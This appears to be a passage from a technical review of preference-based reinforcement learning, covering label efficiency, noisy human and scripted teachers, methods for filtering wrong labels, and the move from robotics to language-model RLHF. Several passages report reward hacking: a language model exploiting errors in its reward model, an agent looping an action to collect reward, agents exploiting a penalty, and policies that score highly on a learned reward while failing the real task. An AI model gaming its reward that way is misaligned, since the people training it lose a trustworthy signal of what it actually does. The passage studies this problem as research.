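People can also give feedback while they watch, rather than compare recorded clips. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) collects continuous scores from people in three visual environments and turns them into preferences between moments close together in time. This reduces the effect of a person's standards drifting during a session. A version that combines reward models trained on several people's feedback did better than a dense reward written by experts. Because the feedback is a stream of scores, a label count would not be comparable with PEBBLE's.

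STAR has not yet made this step. Bai and colleagues name image observations and physical robots as the main directions for future work.

### Real robots

All training in *SENIOR* and in the work of Hejna and Sadigh took place in simulation, so their trials on real robot arms do not show how many human answers a robot would need if it trained in the real world from the start.

On a real robot, practice could take far longer than labelling. *SENIOR* used 250 labels for several of its tasks, which would take a person 17 minutes at four seconds each, but its agents trained for a million steps. At the pace of the four-legged robot described by Haarnoja and colleagues, a million steps would take 12.5 hours, not counting breaks for repairs or resets. *SENIOR* also reduces the practice needed, since its version with Meta-Reward-Net already averaged 88% success after half a million steps.

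In *CRED*'s user study, each participant compared six pairs of robot trajectories for each of two tasks, one on a tabletop and one in navigation. Physical robots then followed the rewards inferred from these answers. The true reward for the tabletop task had four features: the number of points on the path above fruit (weight −0.1), above accessories (−0.1) and above electronics (−2.0), and the length of the path (−1.0).

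Suppose one path has length 3 and passes over electronics at two points, while a detour has length 5 and avoids all the objects. The first scores $-2.0 \times 2 - 1.0 \times 3 = -7$ and the second scores $-5$, so the detour is better. A person who prefers the detour reveals that two points above electronics are worse than two extra units of length. With only four weights to estimate, a few such answers can rule out many combinations of weights.

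PEBBLE's reward network has over a hundred thousand weights and receives no list of relevant features. PEBBLE's agent also has to learn how to move, whereas *CRED* learns which kind of path a person prefers. Six labels are therefore a realistic number for adjusting a robot's priorities, but not for teaching it a new skill from scratch.

### What carries over to language models

Fine-tuning language models is now the main use of preference learning. Bai and colleagues trace how the method moved from robots to text, through early work on summaries and later work on following instructions. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and chooses the better one, and a reward model learns from these choices. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

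The Bradley-Terry formula still applies, but the reward model usually gives one score to a whole answer, so there is no sum over steps. Comparisons can also take much longer, because people have to read the answers and sometimes check facts. If each comparison took a minute, 1,400 labels would take 23 hours instead of 1.6.

Actively choosing which comparisons to label also works well for language models, and is more valuable there because each label is expensive. The 2024 paper *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* applied its uncertainty threshold to language models. Its method matched standard direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, with about half as many labels. This saving is useful but far smaller than the tenfold reductions that robotics papers report on some tasks.

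Uncertainty is hard to measure without a lot of computation, since an ensemble of three reward models with 7 billion weights each has 21 billion weights in total. A smaller design uses one large network with several final layers. If each final layer has 4,096 weights, two extra ones add only 8,192. However, these layers all depend on the same features, so they are more likely than separate models to make the same mistake, and the uncertainty estimate is then more likely to miss the comparisons that would reveal it.

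Updating the reward model during training also applies to language models, for the reason Christiano's team found in Pong. As the language model changes, it starts to write answers unlike those people have compared, and it can exploit errors in the scores the reward model gives them. New comparisons of its current answers can correct these errors.

Many developers instead collect a fixed set of comparisons and keep the language model $\pi$ close to its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They do this by subtracting a penalty from the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

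$$\hat{r}(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that has become 100 times as likely loses 0.46 points. The penalty needs no further labels, but it holds back good changes along with bad ones. Collecting labels in a few large rounds is a compromise, since annotators then don't have to wait for the model after every small update.

Reusing old experience carries over only partly to language models. Old labels remain valid because a judgment about two texts does not depend on which model wrote them, so a new reward model can train on all the old labels. The reward model can also rescore stored answers, just as PEBBLE relabels its replay buffer. Rescoring takes less compute than generating new answers, because a model can process a finished text in one pass but has to generate a new one piece by piece.

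Learning from the rescored answers is harder. Common fine-tuning methods are on-policy, so they can use an old answer only by correcting for how much less likely the current model is to write it. If each of the 500 pieces of an answer has become 1% less likely, the whole answer is $0.99^{500} = 0.0066$ times as likely as before, and an exact correction would remove almost all of its influence. SAC avoids this product because its critic learns from one transition at a time.

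There is also less to gain from relabelling with language models, because a model can produce new answers whenever it has a prompt and enough computing power, while a robot's old experience took real or simulated practice to collect. Direct preference optimisation reuses stored pairs, but it has no separate reward model, so there are no rewards to relabel. The stored pairs can still become less useful as the model's writing becomes less like them, much as the old clips did in the experiments by Hu and colleagues.

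PEBBLE's exploration phase has no close equivalent in language model fine-tuning. The model has already learned to write varied, coherent answers from large amounts of text, so the first comparisons are meaningful. A reward for unfamiliar states would mostly encourage strange text. Later comparisons can reveal little if the tuned model writes nearly the same answer twice. Drawing answers with more randomness, or from different versions of the model, gives people a clearer choice.

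SURF's temporal cropping is also a poor fit for text. A single false sentence can decide a comparison between two answers, and if the crop removes that sentence, the label no longer matches the text.

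## Simulated teachers and human teachers

In most of the experiments that produced these label budgets, a scripted teacher answered every query by comparing summed rewards. How well the results apply to people depends on how much human answers differ from the scripted ones.

### What a scripted teacher makes possible

Recent experiments are far too large for human teachers to label. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested five methods on six simulated tasks at five rates of labelling errors, with ten runs of each combination. Those 1,500 runs used about 19 million labels. At four seconds per label, a person would have needed 21,000 hours, or more than ten years of full-time work. Using a scripted teacher instead also let the researchers set the error rate exactly.

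Unlike any person, the simplest simulated teacher detects a difference of 0.001 between two reward totals as easily as a difference of 40, and its standards never drift. It also needs a reward for every step, so Lee and colleagues use tasks with dense rewards in B-Pref, where hand-designed formulas give the agent partial credit along the way. But people use preference learning mainly when they don't have such a formula.

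### The teachers in B-Pref

B-Pref makes the scripted teacher less perfect in several controlled ways. For two segments of $H$ steps with true reward $r$, the teacher prefers segment $i$ to segment $j$ with probability

$$P[\sigma^i \succ \sigma^j] = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^i_t, a^i_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^i_t, a^i_t)\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^j_t, a^j_t)\right)}.$$

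The rationality constant $\beta$ controls how reliably the teacher picks the better segment. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches always picking the segment with the larger total. The discount $\gamma$ gives earlier steps less weight, so the teacher resembles a viewer who mostly remembers the end of a clip. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carry 65% of the weight.

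The teacher answers a query in four steps:

1. If both segments have a total reward below a skip threshold, it discards the query.
2. If the two totals differ by less than a second threshold, it answers "equally good".
3. Otherwise it draws a preference from the formula.
4. With probability $\varepsilon$, it reverses that preference by mistake.

Suppose segment A has rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and segment B has 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The totals are 1.6 and 1.5. At $\beta = 1$ and without discounting, the teacher prefers A with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.1}) = 0.525$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the weighted totals are 1.379 for A and 1.412 for B, so a short-sighted teacher prefers B. B-Pref defines six teachers, each of which differs from the perfect one in at most one respect:

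| Teacher | Setting | Answer for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | always picks the larger total | A |
| Stoc | $\beta = 1$ | A with probability 0.525 |
| Mistake | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | A with probability 0.9 |
| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | B |
| Equal | declares close totals a tie | a tie, if the threshold is above 0.1 |
| Skip | discards pairs of poor clips | no label, if the threshold is above 1.6 |

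Both thresholds equal 10% of the current policy's average reward over a segment. If an agent earns a total reward of 400 in an episode of 1,000 steps, it averages 20 per 50-step segment, so the threshold is 2. The thresholds therefore rise as the agent improves.

The noise in the Stoc teacher depends on the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. On a locomotion task, two 50-step clips with average rewards of 0.80 and 0.78 differ by 1.0 in total, so at $\beta = 1$ the teacher picks the better one 73% of the time. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these teachers may not match real human behaviour exactly. A more lifelike teacher could combine several of their faults.

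### Ties help, wrong answers hurt

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and the on-policy Preference PPO with all six teachers on Walker, Quadruped, Button Press and Sweep Into, with ten runs each. Both methods did fairly well with correct labels, including those from the Equal and Skip teachers, but often did poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. On Quadruped, the Equal and Skip teachers were more useful than the Oracle.

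B-Pref shows these scores only in charts, but Cheng and colleagues later published numerical scores for PEBBLE with four of the teachers, over five runs. The scores are returns for the first two tasks and success rates in percent for the others.

| Task | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 877 ± 44 | 931 ± 18 | 904 ± 27 | 763 ± 166 |
| Quadruped | 620 ± 194 | 743 ± 107 | 776 ± 66 | 623 ± 200 |
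| Button Press | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Hammer | 37 ± 45 | 53 ± 34 | 55 ± 34 | 48 ± 40 |

The differences on Quadruped and Hammer are smaller than the variation between runs, but on Quadruped they are in the same direction as in B-Pref. The loss function may explain why. An Oracle gives the same label to two clips with total rewards of 20.0 and 20.1 as to two with totals of 5 and 40, so the reward model learns to separate nearly identical clips as firmly as very different ones. Labelling the close pair as a tie prevents this. The result suggests giving human teachers an "equally good" button instead of forcing them to choose.

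Wrong labels do far more damage. With 10,000 labels on Button Press, PEBBLE succeeded in 93% of attempts when 10% of the labels were wrong, but in only 22% when 20% were wrong.

In principle, a reward model can still rank clips correctly when a teacher makes occasional random errors. If a teacher reverses 10% of its answers, the prediction that best fits the labels gives the better clip a probability of 0.9 instead of 1, which leaves the ranking unchanged. But this holds only when many labels cover similar pairs. With few labels, a large network can fit each wrong answer individually by rewarding whatever distinguishes those two clips.

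Errors also reduce the information in each label. When both answers to a question are equally likely, a label with a 10% chance of random error carries 0.53 bits instead of one. At a 40% error rate, it carries only 0.03 bits, so about 34 labels provide as much information as one perfect label.

### Detecting wrong labels

Label smoothing did little against wrong labels in B-Pref, and it did not help in RIME's tests either. Cheng and colleagues instead try to find the wrong labels. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label that strongly contradicts a partly trained reward model is suspect. If the model gives the labelled winner a probability of $P$, RIME measures the contradiction as $-\ln P$ and sorts the labels as follows:

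1. It trusts a label if $-\ln P$ lies below a moving lower threshold.
2. It reverses a label if $-\ln P$ exceeds $3 \ln 10 = 6.91$, which means that the model gave the labelled winner less than one chance in a thousand.
3. It leaves out the labels in between for that update, but checks them again later.

The lower threshold is

$$\tau = -\ln \rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho + \beta_t \, s,$$

where $\rho$ is the largest loss among the labels used in the last update and $s$ is the standard deviation of $-\ln P$ over the labels. The weight $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training, so that RIME is more tolerant at first. With $\rho = 0.3$, $s = 0.5$ and $\beta_t = 1$, the threshold is 1.85. RIME would then trust a label whose winner had a predicted probability of 0.6, leave out one at 0.05 and reverse one at 0.0005.

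The first two terms come from a theorem. If every correct label has a loss of at most $\rho$, the model gives each correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$. A reversed label then has a loss of at least $-\ln(1-e^{-\rho})$, which is close to $-\ln\rho + \rho/2$ for small $\rho$. For $\rho = 0.3$, correct labels have losses of at most 0.3 and wrong ones above 1.35, so a threshold can separate them. The theorem is of little use at the start of training, because the two ranges are separate only if $\rho$ is below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, which requires a model that already ranks every correctly labelled pair correctly.

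RIME tries to give the reward model a better start by training it during exploration to predict the intrinsic reward. Task learning then starts with a reward that matches the one used in exploration, so the agent loses less of what it learned while exploring. On Walker with 30% wrong labels, PEBBLE scored 431. Adding this warm start alone raised the score to 483, adding filtering alone raised it to 457, and adding both raised it to 741.

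The next table compares the two methods with a fixed number of labels, over five runs. Scores are returns for Walker and Quadruped, and success rates in percent for the other tasks.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE, 10% wrong | 20% | 30% | RIME, 10% wrong | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | 749 | 490 | 230 | 909 | 806 | 493 |
| Quadruped | 2,000 | 292 | 171 | 125 | 484 | 400 | 117 |
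| Button Press | 10,000 | 93 | 22 | 18 | 100 | 92 | 39 |
| Hammer | 20,000 | 37 | 20 | 16 | 47 | 41 | 2 |

RIME's advantage was largest when 20% of the labels were wrong. At 30%, it did no better than PEBBLE on Quadruped and worse on Hammer. More labels helped at that error rate. With twice as many, RIME reached a score of 741 on Walker and a success rate of 80% on Button Press, and with four times as many it reached 59% on Hammer. Extra labels helped less on Walker when 40% were wrong, where ten times as many raised the score only from 498 to 555.

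Methods that save labels were more sensitive to labelling errors. Averaged over all five error rates, PEBBLE outperformed SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net on all six tasks. On Walker, PEBBLE scored 692, RUNE 584, Meta-Reward-Net 537 and SURF 211. SURF probably did worst because it trains on cropped copies of every mislabelled clip and on pseudo-labels from a reward model trained on the same errors. The savings these methods show with a perfect teacher may therefore shrink or disappear when the teacher makes mistakes.

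RIME can reject correct labels because it checks them against the reward model they are supposed to correct. If that model has learned to reward a forward left leg, as in the earlier example, RIME may drop or even reverse the teacher's correct answers that contradict it.

*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) reduces this risk by training three reward models at once and having them select labels for each other. In every batch, each model picks the 60% of labels with the smallest loss and passes them to the next model, which trains on those. A model's errors therefore don't directly decide which labels it trains on. On the Hammer task, with 40% of labels wrong, this selection raised the share of correct labels in the training data from 60% to about 80%. Performance on that task was worse when the models selected their own labels.

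TREND also replaces the exploration phase with imitation of one to three expert demonstrations. On Button Press with 40% wrong labels, PEBBLE failed completely, the three models alone reached about 40% success, and adding one demonstration raised this to about 90%. Much of the robustness therefore comes from a kind of feedback that PEBBLE was designed to avoid. The right share of labels to keep also depends on the error rate, which is unknown when people do the labelling.

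TREND also worked with a vision-language model as the teacher, as long as most of the labels were right. On Drawer Open, where 36.4% of the labels from Gemini-1.5-Flash were wrong, TREND succeeded in about 90% of attempts and RL-VLM-F in about 20%. Both methods did poorly on Hammer and Button Press, where up to half the labels were wrong.

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) aims to learn a sound reward without identifying the false labels or assuming how they are distributed.

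### Labels from people outside the research team

Few studies besides Muslimani and Taylor's use teachers who had no part in designing the method. Cheng and colleagues recruited five students from unrelated fields who knew nothing about robotics and told them only that the Hopper should learn to do backflips.

Each student gave 100 labels, ten per session, to train an agent with RIME and another with PEBBLE. The researchers shuffled the clips from both, so the students could not tell which method they were labelling for. Each student spent about five minutes labelling, but waiting for the agents to train brought the total to about 20 minutes. The number of labels does not reflect this waiting time.

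A 40% disagreement between people and a reward function is not equivalent to a scripted teacher with a 40% error rate. With students as teachers, RIME significantly outperformed PEBBLE and produced an agent that did several backflips in a row, even though nearly 40% of the students' answers disagreed with a reward function that experts had written for the backflip. If those disagreements had been random errors, 100 labels would have carried only about three bits of information, enough to choose among eight possibilities, which seems too little for an agent to learn a backflip. The students probably disagreed with the reward function mostly on pairs it scored almost equally, or consistently valued something it left out.

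*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports an even higher figure for human labels on two fixed datasets of a simulated hand manipulating a pen. The labels contradicted the true reward in 60% of the pairs in one dataset and 55% in the other. The paper describes the labels as exceptionally noisy and attributes its method's limited results on these tasks to them. But random labels would contradict the true reward only about half the time, so random mistakes are unlikely to explain the 60% unless the dataset has few labels. People may have judged the pen by a different standard from the benchmark's, in which case a method could follow their preferences well and still score badly.

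Human labels can also train an agent as well as the true reward does, but this depends on the learning method. Kim and colleagues (2022) collected human comparisons for their Preference Transformer, a reward model that takes earlier steps into account and learns how much each moment matters. Bai and colleagues compared several methods trained on these labels. Across four maze datasets, agents averaged 20.2 with a standard reward model, 49.4 with Preference Transformer and 58.7 with STAR, compared with 58.8 for an agent trained on the true reward. Cheng and colleagues count Preference Transformer among the studies that assume expert teachers, so these labels may be better than those of ordinary users.

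### Judging a clip by its decisions

The Bradley-Terry formula in PEBBLE assumes that people compare the total reward in each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people instead judge how good the decisions were. Suppose one clip shows a robot getting up from the floor and another shows a standing robot losing its balance. If the reward measures height, the falling robot may have the larger total because it started upright. A scripted teacher would then choose the clip of the fall, while a person would probably prefer the robot that got up.

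Knox and colleagues measure the quality of decisions by regret, the return an agent gives up by not acting optimally:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right].$$

Here $V^*(s_t)$ is the return from state $s_t$ under the best possible policy, and $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the return if the agent first takes action $a_t$ and then follows that policy. An optimal clip has a regret of zero. The probability that a person prefers $\sigma^1$ is

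$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(\text{regret}(\sigma^1) - \text{regret}(\sigma^0)\right)}.$$

Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and receives a reward of −1 per step. In the first clip it moves two steps towards the goal, and in the second it moves two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual formula gives each a 0.5 probability of being preferred. The first clip has no regret. The second has a regret of 4, because the robot has used two steps and is now seven steps from the goal, which lowers its best possible return from −5 to −9. The regret formula therefore gives the first clip a 0.98 probability of being preferred.

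Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited preferences based on regret identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. Preferences based on summed reward don't always do so, for example when episodes can differ in length. Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which of two equally long segments has the higher sum, so comparing such segments can't determine the constant. But the constant matters if an episode can end early. A reward of +1 per step encourages the agent to delay the end, while −1 encourages it to finish quickly. The locomotion tasks in the Control Suite avoid this problem because their episodes have a fixed length.

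Knox and colleagues trained people on a grid-world driving task and collected their preferences. The regret formula predicted these preferences better than summed reward did, and learning with it tended to produce better policies. A grid world is a favourable test because people can easily see the best route, whereas few people know how a four-legged robot should best move its joints. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the regret model assumes teachers can recognise optimal behaviour, which is less realistic where they have less expertise.

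Regret is also harder to use in a learning algorithm than the sum of predicted rewards that PEBBLE uses. Regret depends on the best possible policy for the learned reward, and that policy changes with every update of the reward model.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward. The network then learns the negative regret of each step, known as the optimal advantage, and the agent treats it as a reward. If the learned values were exact, the mistake would be harmless, because optimal actions would receive 0 and all others less, so acting optimally would still give the highest total. With approximation errors, however, an action that leads back to the same state could have a value slightly above 0, and the agent would then gain reward by repeating it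 forever.

Another reply is to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of bringing people's preferences closer to a chosen formula. Showing participants each clip's summed reward or regret made them follow the target formula closely, but this requires knowing the true reward. Training them to apply the formula also worked, but in a follow-up experiment, participants who had to transfer this training to a new task no longer followed either formula, perhaps because of fatigue. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some settings but not in others.

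Human teachers' labels therefore depend partly on their instructions. Teachers in the 2017 experiments had to choose the clip in which better things happen, which directs attention to outcomes. Asking them which robot made better decisions might have produced different labels for the same clips.

### Accurate predictions and bad policies

Even a perfect teacher does not guarantee a good reward. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* shows that a reward model can predict preferences almost perfectly and still produce a policy that fails. The study used three simulated tasks, in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch on a person's arm:

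1. An expert policy acted with different amounts of randomness, which produced runs of very different quality.
2. The true reward supplied error-free labels for 52,326 pairs of these runs.
3. A reward model trained on the labels, and 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs tested its accuracy.
4. A new agent trained for a million steps on the finished reward model, without further labels.

The table gives averages over three training runs.

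| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward gave the bad policies higher scores than the good ones, so poor training of the agents can't explain these failures. In the reaching task, the bad policy earned a learned reward of 45.0, while the policy trained on the true reward earned 3.4.

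In the feeding task, for example, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in most runs, so the signed distance between spoon and mouth predicted success nearly as well as the absolute distance. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed distance, which keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth and moves behind the person's head. None of the test pairs revealed the mistake, because they came from the same kind of runs. In the reaching task, the agent folded its arm and spun fast because speed was slightly correlated with reward in the data.

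The number of labels is large, but it equals the number of pairs that 324 runs can form, so the labels ranked a modest range of behaviour in great detail. More comparisons of the same runs could not have taught the model what it means to feed someone from behind.

Leaving irrelevant variables out of the reward model's input generally helped. But when the model could not observe a relevant variable, the food, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%, although an agent trained on the true reward with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time. A penalty for departing from the training data made performance worse, because the agent learned to exploit the penalty too.

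The study also tested imperfect teachers modelled on those in B-Pref. These teachers' labels lowered policy quality but hardly affected test accuracy, which was at least as high with the Stoc and Skip teachers as with the Oracle. Skipping pairs of poor clips had helped PEBBLE on Quadruped, but here it may have hurt because the reward model never learned to rank bad behaviour and no later query could teach it to.

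In PEBBLE, the teacher could reject clips of a spinning arm while queries remain, and the paper suggests that collecting labels repeatedly may reduce the problem. But in many experiments the agent keeps training long after the last feedback session. In a simulator, the true reward would reveal a failure during this period. With a human teacher, the behaviour could deteriorate while accuracy on held-out labels stayed above 95%, so someone has to keep watching what the agent does.
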